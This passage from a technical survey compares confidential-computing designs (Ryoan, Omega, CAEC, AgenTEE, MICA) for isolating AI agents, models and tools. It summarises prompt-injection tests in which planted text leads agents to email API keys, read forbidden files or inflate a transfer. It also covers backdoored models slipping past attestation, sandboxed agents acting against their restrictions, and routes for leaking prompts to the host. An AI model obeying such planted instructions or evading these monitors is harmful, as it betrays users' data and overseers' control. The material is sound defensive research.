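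Alice first approves a map of the modules and the links between them. A master enclave starts a Ryoan instance for each module, checks the instances' attestations and forwards them to Alice, who then sends her data. Until then, 23andMe's module may use files and the network freely, since the only secrets it holds are its own. As soon as the module receives Alice's data, Ryoan cuts it off from the operating system. The module can still create temporary files, but Ryoan keeps them in the enclave's memory and deletes them afterwards.

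Ryoan labels both data and modules with the parties whose secrets they hold. The features that reach Amazon's module have Alice's label and 23andMe's, so Ryoan confines that module too. A company's modules can remove only that company's label. A second 23andMe module removes 23andMe's label from the returned classification after checking that the result does not reveal the method. Ryoan removes Alice's label only when it sends the answer to Alice over an encrypted connection. These labels enforce Lampson's rule of transitivity. They apply to whole enclaves, so they are simpler and coarser than the labels in an agent's own software.

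### What Ryoan demands and what it costs

To confine a module, Ryoan requires developers to compile it for Google's Native Client, a sandbox that inspects machine code as it loads and rejects any that could reach outside its own memory or call the operating system directly. The module cannot generate code while it runs, and everything it needs, including any database, must fit in memory. After each request, Ryoan destroys the module or returns it to the state it was in before it received any secrets.

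The length of a module's output could reveal something about the data, so Ryoan requires it to be a fixed polynomial function of the length of the input. A spam filter's output, for instance, could be as long as the email plus a constant number of bytes for the rating. Ryoan pads outputs that are too short and cuts off those that are too long. It also reads all of a module's input before the module starts, and sends nothing on until the module has finished. The links between modules may not form a loop, so no module processes the same data twice.

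Running time can also leak information. Ryoan's threat model excludes running time and the side effects of processor hardware, although Ryoan limits leaks through running time to one opportunity per request. Padding the running time to one of *n* preset lengths would limit the leak to log₂ *n* bits, or three bits for eight lengths. A single fixed length would leak nothing, but Hunt and colleagues left that for future work.

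The Ryoan paper measures the overhead with four applications on a laptop that had an early SGX processor. Ryoan took 27% longer than ordinary Linux to classify images, 48% longer to filter email, 91% longer to translate text and 419% longer to analyse health data. Each health request needed only about a millisecond of work, compared with about two seconds for an image, so confining and resetting the modules took most of the time.

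These figures are partly estimates, because Ryoan needs the second version of SGX, which was not yet available in hardware. Hunt and colleagues simulated how long its new instructions would take. If those instructions took ten times as long as assumed, running times would rise by a further 4% to 25%, depending on the application.

To reset a module, Ryoan copies its memory after it loads and restores the changed parts after each request, which takes less than 10 milliseconds. Reloading the module each time would be impractical. The virus scanner in the email application, for example, takes about 25 seconds to load its database but only about an eighth of a second to process an email.

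An agent would break most of these rules because it exchanges messages with its model in a loop, remembers earlier work, writes code as it runs, and needs outside tools after it has seen the user's data. Al Sadi and colleagues call Ryoan a poor fit for agents for similar reasons, and because every party has to trust its sandbox.

### Omega's three privilege levels

Omega lets agents loop, remember and use outside tools, and it checks the messages they send. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes its design, which runs many agents from different owners in a single CVM under a privileged monitor. The CVM runs on AMD's SEV-SNP, and the model runs on an Nvidia H100 graphics processor (GPU), whose confidential mode protects prompts and model weights in the GPU's own memory.

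Omega's monitor runs at level 0, the highest of AMD's privilege levels. It sets the memory permissions of the lower levels and keeps the measurements that Omega takes at startup. The Trusted Agent Platform and the orchestrator run at level 1. The platform manages the GPU, storage and network, and the orchestrator starts agents and applies their policies. The agents and the service that runs the model are at level 2.

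All the agents run at the same privilege level, so the platform gives each one its own address space to stop it from reading another's memory, as an ordinary operating system does for its programs. An agent must go through the orchestrator to use the network, the disk or the model. The model service has its own compartment, and agents cannot read the weights. Several agents can share one model, each with its own adapter, a small set of extra weights that tunes the model for a task.

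This arrangement would suit the user in the running example. The company would supply the model's weights, but Omega's software would run the model in a compartment with no network access, so the company would not receive the prompts. However, the company would have to trust Omega with its weights.

The Omega prototype that Bodea and colleagues tested does not have the separate privilege levels, and they ran it without the measured start-up. They estimate that switching between levels would add at most 0.03% to an agent's running time, but the strength of the isolation remains untested. Omega also requires trusting more software than a small monitor would, because the prototype's TCB includes a Linux-based platform and an orchestrator written in Python.

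### Attesting the agent, the model and its adapters

Ordinary CVM attestation measures the virtual machine as a whole, so it does not show which agent or model produced an answer. Omega adds that information in two stages.

The first covers the platform, and each user goes through it once. The AMD hardware measures the monitor, which checks the firmware and the platform as they load and stops if either differs from its expected value. The platform then verifies the GPU's attestation and opens an encrypted link to the GPU. When the user sends a random challenge, the hardware signs a report that includes the challenge, a hash of the GPU's report and a hash of a new public key. The user can then set up an encrypted connection that must end in this instance of Omega.

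The second stage covers the application. On first use, Omega fetches the agent's code, the model, the adapters and the agent provider's policy from a registry, measures them and stores the measurements. For each request, it measures only the user's input, the user's policy and the answer. It combines these with the stored measurements in a short report, which it returns with the answer. Bodea and colleagues call this differential attestation, because Omega measures only what has changed for each new report. The report also gives the user evidence of which policies Omega loaded.

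In tests of Omega, attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 seconds and the agent 1.6 seconds. Omega can reuse most of these attestation results. Attesting the input and output added about 0.2 seconds to each request.

Bodea and colleagues also checked the protocol with the Tamarin prover, a tool for analysing security protocols. The main property for the second stage is

AttD(*U*, *r*, *d*, *c*_G) at *t*ᵢ and Req(*r*, *c*_app) at *t*ⱼ ⟹ Exe(*d*, *r*, *c*_G, *c*_app) at some *t*ₖ < *t*ᵢ

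Here AttD means that user *U* has verified the report and accepted *d* as the answer to request *r*, and Req means that *r* calls for the agent, model, data and policy in *c*_app. The property guarantees that Exe had already occurred, meaning that an Omega platform with configuration *c*_G had computed *d* from *r* using exactly those components. It also requires that an attacker who controls the network never learns *r* or *d*. The proof assumes that the hardware's reports and the connection to the registry are secure. It covers only the attestation protocol, so the code that applies the policies could still contain a mistake.

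### The path of a tool call

Omega's agents reach tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and other agents through the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A). A policy can restrict which server or agent receives a message, which function the message calls and what argument values it passes. It can also limit how often an agent calls a function, or require the user's approval. Omega blocks any tool that the policy does not explicitly allow.

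One of Bodea and colleagues' examples is a financial application with two agents. A coordinator takes the user's request and fetches market data, and an analyst interprets the data. The coordinator has this policy:

```
allow_tools :- functionIs("market_data")
allow_a2a :- endpointIs(f"{analyst_id}")
```

The first rule lets the coordinator call only the market-data tool. The second lets it send messages only to the analyst, whose identifier the application fills in when it starts that agent.

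1. The model proposes a tool call or a message to the analyst, and the coordinator passes it to the orchestrator.
2. The orchestrator checks the message against the rules. The policy engine runs outside the agent's own memory, so the agent should not be able to alter it.
3. If the rules do not allow the message, the orchestrator returns an error, and the coordinator can try something else.
4. If the rules allow a tool call, the orchestrator hands it to the platform, which sends it to the outside service. If they allow a message to the analyst, the orchestrator delivers it through shared memory inside the CVM and wakes the analyst.
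5. Omega records the call and the decision in a log designed to reveal any later change. The user receives the relevant part of the log with the final answer.

The policy language has no conditions on the prompts an agent sends to its model. Bodea and colleagues reason that a bad plan has no effect until the agent acts on it through a tool or another agent.

Like Progent's rules, Omega's can restrict the value of an argument but do not record where it came from.

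### Tests against planted instructions

To test the policies, Bodea and colleagues adapted MCPSecBench, a security benchmark for agents that use MCP. They wrote their own attacks in five categories, with 20 user prompts each, and placed the attacker's text directly in the model's context. Mock tools reported whether the agent had called them as the attacker wanted. The results below are averages over ten runs with GPT OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

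| Attack | What the planted text asks for | Success without policy | Success with policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data exfiltration | Email the user's API keys to a stranger | 99.5% | 0% |
| Multiple tool invocation | Buy a second guitar | 90% | 0% |
| Resource access violation | Read a forbidden file | 100% | 0% |
| Privilege escalation | Display the user's credentials | 99.5% | 0% |
| Execution flow disruption | Add 1,000 to a money transfer | 100% | 0%, if the user refuses |

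The zeros show that the engine applies its rules correctly, but not that users could write adequate rules for attacks they had not foreseen. Bodea and colleagues knew the attacks when they wrote the policies, and each policy ruled out the call that the attacker wanted. In the transfer attack, the policy requires the user to confirm the payment, so the outcome depends on whether the user notices the wrong amount.

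Blocking a harmful call also did not always get the agent back to its task. GPT OSS 120B made the correct tool call for 99% of prompts without planted text, 71.2% with it, and 81% with both planted text and Omega's policy. The much smaller 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 fell from 76% to 18.3% with planted text and recovered only to 27.3% with the policy. Bodea and colleagues did not test the policy without an attack, so it is unclear how often the rules would block legitimate work. Each policy check took about 40 milliseconds, compared with 1.67 seconds for a typical answer from the model.

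### The savings from sharing a CVM

Giving every agent its own CVM uses a lot of resources. Each CVM needs its own operating system, takes about 18 seconds to start, and counts towards SEV-SNP's limit of roughly 500 per machine. Bodea and colleagues compared Omega with three alternatives that give each agent its own environment. Containers are the lightest of these because they share the host's operating system, but they do not protect the agent from the host.

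| Omega's result | Against containers | Against ordinary virtual machines | Against separate CVMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak memory | 1.54 GiB more | 5.66 times less | 10.55 times less |
| Time to start an agent | 3.3 times longer | 65.2 times shorter | 181.2 times shorter |
| Time per step on web tasks | 36% longer | 7% longer | 5% to 20% shorter |

The memory test used idle agents. Omega's times, including those in the start-up test, exclude the measurements it makes for attestation. Its agents start in about a tenth of a second because the confidential virtual machine (CVM) is already running. The web tasks came from WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites. Much of the remaining gap on these tasks comes from the GPU's confidential mode, which the containers and ordinary virtual machines did not use.

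Messages between agents were also faster in Omega. Two agents completed an exchange in a third to a seventh of the time the alternatives needed, and chains of agents ran up to 7.4 times as fast as in separate CVMs. The gain comes from using shared memory where the alternatives used HTTP. These speedups are smaller than the more than tenfold improvement that Bodea and colleagues claim in their introduction.

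The quick start matters most when agents come and go. Bodea and colleagues simulated 10,000 agents on 64 machines, with about a million requests timed according to records from Microsoft's Azure cloud. With separate CVMs, one request in a hundred waited 38 seconds or more for its agent to be ready. Omega's comparable delay was about 20 times shorter, close to that of containers.

### Trusting a shared mediator

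A mediator inside the enclave can read the messages it controls. Omega could allow a call that pays one seller and block the same call to another account. MICA, which enforces its policies from outside the enclave, controls only whether a channel exists and what kind of access it gives.

However, everyone has to accept the same mediator. In the running example, the agent's company and the model's company would trust Omega with proprietary material, and the user would trust it with the prompts. A new version of the platform would have a new measurement, which all three would have to approve. A flaw in the orchestrator could also expose every agent in the CVM, whereas separate CVMs would limit the damage.

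Omega treats a component as untrusted until the component has been measured. It then assumes that the component behaves as measured and does not defend against a later compromise. This limitation matters less for an agent inside the CVM than for an outside tool, because the policy still applies to every tool call the agent makes. If the policy allows an outside search service, Omega can verify the service's identity but cannot control what the service does with the queries.

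The assumption is also weak for models. Bodea and colleagues list attestation as Omega's defence against models with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers. Attestation would reveal that someone had replaced the approved model, but not that the model's own company had added a backdoor before registering the weights. Forough and colleagues make the same point about poisoned weights. If such a model passed attestation, the policy would be the only check on what it made the agent do.

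Al Sadi and colleagues complain that monitors leave their guarantees implicit. This applies only partly to Omega, because its reports include measurements of the policies, though the user still has to trust the orchestrator to enforce them. Al Sadi and colleagues also worry that an agent inside a sandbox may notice its restrictions and act against them. Omega does tell agents when it blocks their calls, but Bodea and colleagues credit that feedback with helping agents return to the task in their tests.

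A more basic limit is that a monitor controls only its own CVM. Once Omega releases a message to a component outside that CVM, it cannot restrict where the component sends the data. Al Sadi and colleagues argue that to extend the guarantee across a pipeline, every CVM would have to run the same stack. If each company kept its own CVM and software, the agent and the model would again have to encrypt everything they send through the host, unless their CVMs could share memory that the host cannot read.

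## Shared memory between enclaves in CAEC and AgenTEE

Two ordinary CVMs on the same machine cannot share memory privately. Al Sadi and colleagues point out that the host can also access any memory the CVMs share, whichever company made the processor.

The agent and the model therefore have to encrypt their messages. Each message also needs an integrity check and a sequence number, because the host could alter a message or deliver an old one again. The two CVMs need these protections even when they run on neighbouring cores of one chip.

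*CAEC* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) adds a third kind of memory to Arm CCA, called "confidential shared memory", which chosen realms can share. This memory lies in the Realm world, so CCA's hardware already blocks the host from accessing it. CAEC extends the Realm Management Monitor (RMM) to control which realms can use it.

### How two realms set up a shared region

Every shared region has one owner, which CAEC calls the provider realm. The other realms that use the region are consumers. A realm can own one region and be a consumer of another. To set up a region that the agent's realm owns and shares with the model's realm, the two realms take the following steps.

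1. The agent's realm picks a range of addresses in its own protected memory and asks the RMM to turn it into a shared region. The RMM checks that the range starts and ends on page boundaries and does not overlap another shared region. It then records the region and notifies the host, which has to supply physical memory for the whole range.
2. The two companies check each other's realms. Each obtains the other realm's attestation report and compares the software and configuration with what it expects. The report also contains an identifier for the realm, which the company passes to its own realm.
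3. The agent's realm offers the region to the realm with the model's identifier and chooses read-only or read-write access. The RMM records the offer.
4. The model's realm reserves a range of the same size in its own address space. The RMM repeats the checks on boundaries and overlap and records the acceptance. The host takes back any memory that it had already placed behind those addresses.
5. The model's realm asks to attach. The RMM looks for both the offer and the acceptance, then maps the agent's physical pages into the model's address space with the access that the agent's realm chose.

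After this, both realms use the region like any other memory, and the RMM plays no part in individual messages.

CAEC had to add the identifier because standard CCA has no secure identifier for a realm. In standard CCA, the RMM identifies each realm by the physical address of its descriptor, which the host chooses. A hostile host could wait until the agent's company had approved the model's realm, then shut that realm down and start a malicious one at the same address. CAEC's RMM gives every new realm a fresh identifier and includes it in the signed report with the measurements. A replacement realm would have a different identifier, so the offer in step 3 would not apply to it.

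Only the owner can admit another realm to a region. The overlap check in step 4 stops a consumer from offering the same pages to a third realm without the owner's knowledge. The owner can withdraw access at any time, and the RMM then removes the consumer's mapping and clears any cached copies of it from the processor. The host can still refuse to supply pages, which would stop the realms from communicating but would not expose their data.

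CAEC relies on the RMM, which companies already trust if they use CCA, so they don't all have to accept a mediator inside a CVM, as they do with Omega. Arm plans a feature called planes that would divide one realm into several compartments, which could also share memory. But the number of compartments would be fixed when the realm starts, and every compartment's security would depend on the supervisor in the first one.

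That firmware grows as a result, and the CAEC paper gives the growth as both 6% (1,825 added lines) and 4% (1,062 lines) of an RMM of about 29,000 lines. Neither figure includes the changes to the host's software or to the operating system inside the realms. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but it also gives two line counts each for the host kernel module (525 and 394) and the realm's driver (594 and 467), so the 4% is probably left over from an earlier count. The new code hasn't been formally verified, whereas Li and colleagues verified an early version of the firmware that it extends.

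### What shared memory saves

CAEC measured messaging overhead by running two programs in separate realms and having them exchange messages of various sizes. The baseline was the same exchange through memory that the host can read, with the messages encrypted in software using OpenSSL or MbedTLS. CCA hardware was not yet on sale, so the tests ran on OpenCCA, a prototype that imitates it on an inexpensive board.

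| CAEC's result | Against OpenSSL | Against MbedTLS |
|---|---|---|
| Time to deliver a message | 24 to 212 times shorter | 4.4 to 203 times shorter |
| Processor cycles | 25 to 209 times fewer | 4.5 to 200 times fewer |
| Data transferred per second | 26 to 204 times more | 4.8 to 194 times more |

The gains grow with message size. Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues report the smallest gains over MbedTLS for 64-kilobyte messages in *Confidential, Attestable, and Efficient Inter-CVM Communication with ArmCCA*, a poster on the same system.

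The team also sent unencrypted messages through host-readable memory, and these were as fast as CAEC's. CAEC's whole speed advantage therefore comes from leaving out the cryptography, and its size depends on which cryptography CAEC replaces. Al Sadi and colleagues tested the same kind of channel for MICA on the same type of board, and it delivered messages only 2.5 to 14.5 times as fast as encrypted exchange. They also used OpenSSL, but with different settings and a different message format.

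Copying and encryption take up to half of a CVM's cycles, so eliminating them would at most double an application's speed, not make it 209 times as fast.

Sharing can also save memory, because several realms can run a language model from a single copy. The CAEC team measured the minimum memory that two or three realms needed to answer ten typical queries without stalling or running out. With GPT-2 (177 megabytes), two realms needed 960 megabytes with separate copies and 800 with a shared one, a reduction of 16.6%. Three realms with the larger GPT-2 Medium went from 3,000 megabytes to 2,150, a reduction of 28.3%. The paper's reported reductions range from 16.6% to 44.4%. In the GPT-2 tests, sharing saved slightly less than one copy of the model for every realm after the first, so the reduction is greater with larger models and more realms.

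GPT-2 answered queries as quickly with its weights in shared memory as in private memory, taking 13.4 seconds on average in both cases.

This arrangement suits a company that runs several realms of its own, or a model whose weights are public. It suits the model's company in the running example less well, because a realm that runs the model from shared memory has to be able to read the weights, and read-only access doesn't prevent it from copying them. A company that wants to keep its weights secret has to run the model in its own realm and let other realms send it prompts.

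### Separate realms for the agent, the model and the applications

*AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) takes this second approach. It uses CAEC to build an agent pipeline on a phone or similar device, and runs the agent program, the model and each third-party application in separate realms.

The trust relationships differ from those in the running example. The user owns the device and trusts its operating system. The companies that supply the components trust neither the operating system nor each other, because each has something to protect on a machine it does not own. The agent's company wants to protect the agent's code and its system prompt, which tells the model how to behave and which tools it may use. The model's company wants to protect the model's weights, and an application's company wants to protect its passwords, API keys and business logic.

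The model's realm also protects the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for the text the model has already processed. An attacker might be able to reconstruct the system prompt by reading the cache, or steer the model by changing the cache without altering any visible text.

Each company starts its realm from a public image. The realm opens an encrypted connection to the company and sends an attestation report. If the company verifies the report, it sends its secret code, prompt or weights over that connection. This keeps the secrets out of the image, where anyone could read them, but it also means that the initial measurement covers only the public image. Another company that checks this measurement learns which software received the agent's code, but nothing about the code itself.

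The agent's realm and the model's realm then set up a shared region through CAEC. AgenTEE adds a 184-line Python module that divides the region into several channels, each carrying messages in one direction at a time.

Suppose the user asks for a four-day trip on a fixed budget. An ordinary app on the device forwards the request to the agent's realm. The agent combines it with the system prompt and writes the result into the shared region. The model's realm reads the text, generates a plan and writes it back. If the trip needs a booking, the agent can call a travel company's application in a third realm, which contacts the company using its own credentials. The agent then returns an answer to the app. The host can see the user's request and the answer, but not the system prompt, the weights or the messages between realms.

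### The cost of AgenTEE's isolation

Abdollahi and colleagues built two agents to test AgenTEE, a chatbot and an itinerary planner. The chatbot puts a short, fixed system prompt before the user's message. The itinerary planner takes a destination, trip length, budget, interests and other constraints, and asks the model for a daily schedule with activities and estimated costs. Its prompts and answers are longer, so it uses both the model and the channel more heavily.

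AgenTEE tests each agent with two small models in three set-ups. The agent and the model run as ordinary processes under one operating system in the first, in separate ordinary virtual machines in the second, and in AgenTEE's realms in the third. They communicate through shared memory in all three. The table gives the median time from the agent's query to the model's answer, over nine typical queries.

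| Agent and model | Ordinary processes | Ordinary virtual machines | AgenTEE | AgenTEE's overhead against processes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, GPT-2 Medium | 93.45 s | 96.29 s | 98.25 s | 5.14% |
| Chatbot, Llama 3.2 1B | 277.80 s | 284.90 s | 289.55 s | 4.23% |
| Itinerary, GPT-2 Medium | 163.82 s | 168.99 s | 170.77 s | 4.24% |
| Itinerary, Llama 3.2 1B | 462.31 s | 473.26 s | 485.18 s | 4.95% |

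The paper summarizes this as an overhead of less than 5.15%. It lists 4.08% for the last row, but the times give 4.95%. Compared with ordinary virtual machines, the overhead was at most 2.52%. In most of the tests, more of the slowdown came from using virtual machines than from making them confidential.

The 5.15% limit applies to the whole exchange. The model's own computation slowed by up to 6.57% in the chatbot test with GPT-2 Medium. The slowdown for the whole exchange was smaller in that test because the ordinary processes spent 1.29 seconds outside the model's computation, compared with 0.03 seconds in AgenTEE.

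Everything outside the model's computation took 0.03 seconds or less in three of AgenTEE's four tests, so encrypting the messages might not have made these agents noticeably slower. The tests show that separate realms have acceptable overhead, but not how much CAEC reduces it, because they did not include an encrypted version. Shared memory could help more on a faster device or in a pipeline that moves more data, such as images or large documents.

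Abdollahi and colleagues also left the third-party applications out of their measurements. They timed only the exchange between agent and model, which they consider the main source of overhead. An agent that calls several applications would need more realms, each with its own operating system in memory, and the paper gives no figures for such a setup.

### What a peer can do with the data

CAEC and AgenTEE let each company check which realm is at the other end of a channel, though in AgenTEE this may mean only that the realm started from a known public image. Neither system limits what that realm does with the data it receives. CAEC stops a consumer from passing on access to the owner's pages, but the consumer can still copy their contents and keep the copy after the owner withdraws access.

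In the running example, the model's realm would still share its buffers with the host, so the user would be no better protected from the model's company than with encrypted messages.

The CAEC poster describes the realm owners as mutually distrustful, while Al Sadi and colleagues write that CAEC assumes mutual trust. Both descriptions are fair, because the owners must trust one another with whatever they put into the shared region but not with their realms' private memory, which the RMM keeps separate.

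AgenTEE's threat model has a similar limit. It covers an agent's company trying to obtain the model's weights or an application's secrets, but not an agent that misuses data it received in its normal work. The paper cites planted instructions in emails and documents as a reason agents need stronger isolation. Keeping the system prompt secret may make such instructions harder to tailor to a particular agent. But if the agent follows them anyway, it can send the user's data to an application. A travel application has to contact the outside world to book anything, so the data could then leave the device.

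*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) also builds on CAEC's shared memory, but assumes the agent may be hostile from the outset. MICA deals with the untrusted recipient by making a realm's access to shared memory depend on which other channels its peers have.

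## How MICA decides which channels may exist

MICA connects realms only if their communication policies agree. A communication policy states in machine-readable form which channels a component may have and what requirements its peers, the components at the other ends, must meet. Each company writes one for its own component. The Realm Management Monitor (RMM) compares the policies before it opens any protected shared memory, then enforces each component's policy for as long as the component runs.

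The policies restrict channels because Al Sadi and colleagues assume that components do their advertised jobs but may try to leak data, even together with the host. MICA therefore addresses a model that answers well while copying every prompt to the cloud provider, but not one that gives bad advice. The client has to trust the processor, CCA's firmware with MICA's additions, and the gateways that communicate with the host. It does not have to trust the rest of the pipeline to keep data secret, however large that code is or however often it changes. The threat model excludes timing and microarchitectural channels.

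### The policy file

A policy lists peers and channels. The MICA paper gives an example file for a component called P1, which has one named peer, P2, and shares one region of memory.

| Entry | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Self | P1 | The component that uploads this policy is P1 |
| Peer P1 | hash 0xabcd, gateway true, strict false | P1 may use memory that the host can read |
| Peer P2 | hash 0xefab, gateway false, strict true | P2 may not use such memory, and may have no channels beyond those in this file |
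| Memory channel Mem1 | size 0x4000000, protected | A 64-megabyte region that the host cannot read |
| Mem1, entry for P2 | R | P2 may read the region but not write to it |
| Mem1, entry for ANY | RW, count −1 | Any number of unlisted components may read and write it |
| Transfer CF1 | owner P2, exceptions 1 and 4, allow | These exceptions in P2 reach the host unaltered |
| Transfer CF2 | owner P1, call 0, scrub | MICA obscures the details when P1 makes this call to the host |

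The names P1 and P2 apply only within this file. P2's company can use different names in its own policy, and the RMM matches each name to its realm.

A policy can include the hash from a peer's initial attestation report, in which case P1 connects only to a realm that started from the expected code. The company then has to issue a new policy whenever the peer's vendor releases an update. Without a hash, the RMM identifies the peer by the memory the two realms share and accepts any realm there whose channels satisfy the policy. A substitute model would then face the same restrictions as the real one, but nobody could be sure that it did the advertised job. Hashes matter more for gateways, because a gateway's code determines what leaves the group.

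The RMM measures each policy separately instead of including it in these hashes. If the hashes covered the policies, two companies could never finish writing policies that name each other, because P1's policy would contain P2's hash, which would depend on P2's policy, which would contain P1's hash.

Each peer also has two true-or-false properties. Gateway determines whether the peer may use memory that the host can read, and strict determines whether the peer is limited to the channels in this policy. In the example, P2 is strict and its only memory channel in the file is read-only, so it can receive data through shared memory but cannot pass any on that way.

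A memory channel has a size, a type and a set of mappings. The type is protected if only enclaves can use the region and unprotected if the host can use it too. Each mapping names a component and the maximum access it may have to the region, which can be any combination of read, write and execute. A mapping can also require the region to appear at a fixed address. Few components need to execute code from shared memory, but execute permission lets one peer supply code to another without a private copy.

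The example file marks P1 as a gateway but declares no unprotected memory. The RMM removes any host-readable memory that a policy doesn't declare, so P1 would need another entry to exchange data with the host through memory.

The ANY entry admits components that P1's company does not know in advance. This suits a component that offers a service, such as access to a device. The entry sets the access rights of the admitted components and how many may join, and a negative count removes the limit. But it does not restrict what else those components are connected to, so P1's policy allows data in the example's shared region to reach a component with its own path to the host. A company should therefore keep secrets out of a region that is open to any component, or at least set the count to the number of clients it expects.

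Any memory the file does not mention stays private to the realm. If a company forgets to declare a channel, its pipeline will not work, which is safer than a leak.

### Transfers of execution to the host

Even without shared memory, a realm hands execution to the host when it calls the host for a service or when the host must handle an event such as a page fault. The host learns something from each transfer, so a component could use these transfers as a covert channel.

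MICA therefore lets a policy set rules for them. A rule names the component it applies to, states whether it covers calls or exceptions, and lists the particular ones by number. It then chooses one of three treatments:

- **Allow** passes the transfer to the host with all the information that the processor architecture normally provides.
- **Scrub** obscures that information before the host receives control. The method depends on the kind of transfer and is part of the firmware.
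- **Block** drops the event. This is the default for every call or exception that the policy does not mention.

Blocking everything would let a realm occupy a processor core indefinitely, because the host could not interrupt it. MICA can therefore treat one kind of event, such as a secure timer on Arm, as scrubbed even if the policy would block it.

A policy can include rules for a peer as well as for its owner. In the example, P1's file sets the rule for P2's exceptions. This resembles what Lampson called masking, in which the customer who calls a confined program determines what the program may put into its legitimate and covert channels. Lampson also required the supervisor to enforce the customer's choice, and the RMM does this in MICA. Scrubbing is only best effort, so it offers a weaker guarantee than removing shared memory.

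### From start-up to a fixed policy

A realm cannot follow such rules from the moment it starts, because it needs the host's help to boot. Until the realm uploads a policy, MICA leaves it unrestricted but keeps it out of all protected channels. An unrestricted realm can send the host any data it holds, but it has not yet received any data from its peers.

On Arm CCA, a policy takes effect as follows.

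1. The host creates the realm in the usual way and gives the RMM an additional page to hold the policy. It also supplies the pages for the protected channels and marks them as shared. The RMM records which realms map each shared page, but it withholds all access rights, so a realm that tries to use the page too early causes a fault.
2. The realm boots with ordinary access to the host. Al Sadi and colleagues recommend that it fill its entire address space with memory at this stage, because the policy may later block the page faults by which it would ask for more.
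3. The realm uploads its policy. A driver in its operating system translates the file into a binary format, and the RMM copies the result into the page set aside for it, which the realm cannot access. The RMM also locks the realm's memory mappings so that the host cannot change them.
4. The RMM unmaps all host-readable memory that the policy does not declare.
5. The RMM checks that the regions the host marked as shared correspond one to one with the protected channels in the policy. Their sizes must match, and no physical page may appear twice. Otherwise, a realm with read-only access to a page at one address could have write access to the same page at another.
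6. The RMM compares the policy with those of the realm's peers and of every other component it can reach through them.
7. If all the checks succeed, the RMM adds a hash of the policy to one of the realm's extensible measurements and turns on the access rights. A channel becomes active once at least two realms with validated policies map it.

If a check fails, the RMM terminates the realm that just uploaded its policy, even if another company's policy caused the failure. Al Sadi and colleagues chose termination for simplicity and note that the RMM could instead reject the new policy and return an error. A hostile host could also cause failures by marking the wrong pages, but CCA already lets the host refuse to run a realm.

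Nobody can change a policy after upload. If a realm could change its policy, it might pass the checks with a harmless one and add a channel to the host once it had the user's prompts. A company whose component needs another channel therefore has to start a new realm with a new policy.

The checks do not require trusting the realm's operating system, even though its driver translates and uploads the policy. If a compromised driver uploaded a looser policy than the company wrote, the RMM would compare the uploaded policy with the peers' conditions, and the policy's hash would differ from the one the company expected.

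MICA does most of its processing during this set-up. Once the channel is active, the RMM does no work for individual messages, as in CAEC. On the OpenCCA prototype, uploading and checking a policy took about 1.5 seconds, and MICA's extra steps made realms 2% to 4% slower to boot. Setting up protected memory took about 0.06 seconds per page, five times as long as for host-readable memory. The tests used regions of 64 pages, which take about four seconds at that rate. The 64-megabyte region in the example file has 16,384 pages and would take about 16 minutes at the same rate, so regions that large would need a faster implementation.

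### A model joins an agent and a network service

Al Sadi and colleagues illustrate the comparison of policies with an agent pipeline of three realms. The agent and a network service have already uploaded their policies and formed a group. The model now wants to join. Only the network service may communicate with the host. Policies along these lines would produce that arrangement:

| Policy | Memory channels it declares | Conditions on peers |
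|---|---|---|
| Network service | Memory shared with the host; a protected region shared with the agent | The agent is not a gateway |
| Agent | A protected region shared with the network service; another shared with the model | The network service is a gateway with the expected hash; the model is strict and not a gateway |
| Model | A protected region shared with the agent | The agent is not a gateway |

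The RMM treats the components as points in a graph and the memory channels as lines between them. It starts from the new component and works through a queue of channels to check.

1. The queue starts with the only channel in the model's policy, the region it shares with the agent.
2. The RMM finds out which realm the model's policy means by "agent". It uses the hash if the policy includes one. Otherwise, it looks up which realms map the same physical pages and have already uploaded policies. If more than one realm could fit the description, the check fails.
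3. The RMM compares the two policies. They must agree on the size of the region and the access rights. The agent must not be a gateway, as the model's policy requires. The model must not be a gateway either, and it must have no channels that are missing from the agent's policy.
4. The RMM marks this connection as visited and adds the agent's channels to the queue. It skips the region shared with the model, which it has just checked, and takes up the region shared with the network service.
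5. The RMM identifies the network service and compares its policy with the agent's in the same way. The agent's policy expects a gateway, so the network service's access to the host causes no conflict.
6. No unchecked channel leads to another realm. The RMM gives the model access to its region, and the agent can start sending prompts.

Suppose instead that the model's company wants to copy the prompts to the host. It could declare host-readable memory in the model's policy, but step 3 would then fail because the agent's policy does not allow the model to be a gateway. The RMM would terminate the model's realm before it had read any prompts. If the company left that memory out of the policy and had the model write to it anyway, the write would fail because the RMM would already have unmapped the memory. A model that never uploaded a policy would keep its access to the host, but it could not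 access the region that holds the prompts.

The agent's company has to write the right conditions into its policy, but it does not have to examine the model's code in any of these cases.

The RMM checks the whole group because a new component can break a condition set by a component it never communicates with. Suppose a logging service requests shared memory with the model after the group has formed. The logging service has no direct connection to the agent, but the agent's policy limits the model to one channel. The RMM would find the conflict by following the connections from the logging service through the model to the agent.

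### Why conditions on a peer's channels limit where data can go

If a policy covered only the agent's own channels, the model could still pass the prompts on. Lampson's rule of transitivity therefore requires every untrusted program that a confined program calls to be confined too. MICA's strict property puts that rule in a form the firmware can check.

If the agent's policy marks the model as strict, all the model's channels and peers must appear in the agent's policy. The model can then pass data through memory only to a component that the agent's company has listed. If that component is also strict, the same rule applies to its channels, and so on along the pipeline. Al Sadi and colleagues call this MICA's inductive step. Data can leave the listed part of the pipeline only through a component that the agent's company has accepted as a gateway or chosen not to mark as strict.

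The argument holds whatever the components do with the data, because even a summary or encrypted copy of a prompt can leave through shared memory only over the listed channels.

Access rights make the restriction more precise by giving a channel a direction. If one component can write to a region and another can only read it, data moves only from the writer to the reader. Two such regions with opposite access rights could carry messages in both directions between the same components.

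The restriction becomes much weaker if the agent's policy sets strict to false for the model. As long as the policy states that the model is not a gateway, the model still cannot share memory with the host. But it can share memory with another realm that the agent's policy does not mention, and that realm may be a gateway. The user's prompts could then go from the agent to the model, then to the other realm, and then to the host, without breaking the agent's policy. The RMM would not prevent the connection, but a careful client could notice the extra realm in the group's attestation report.

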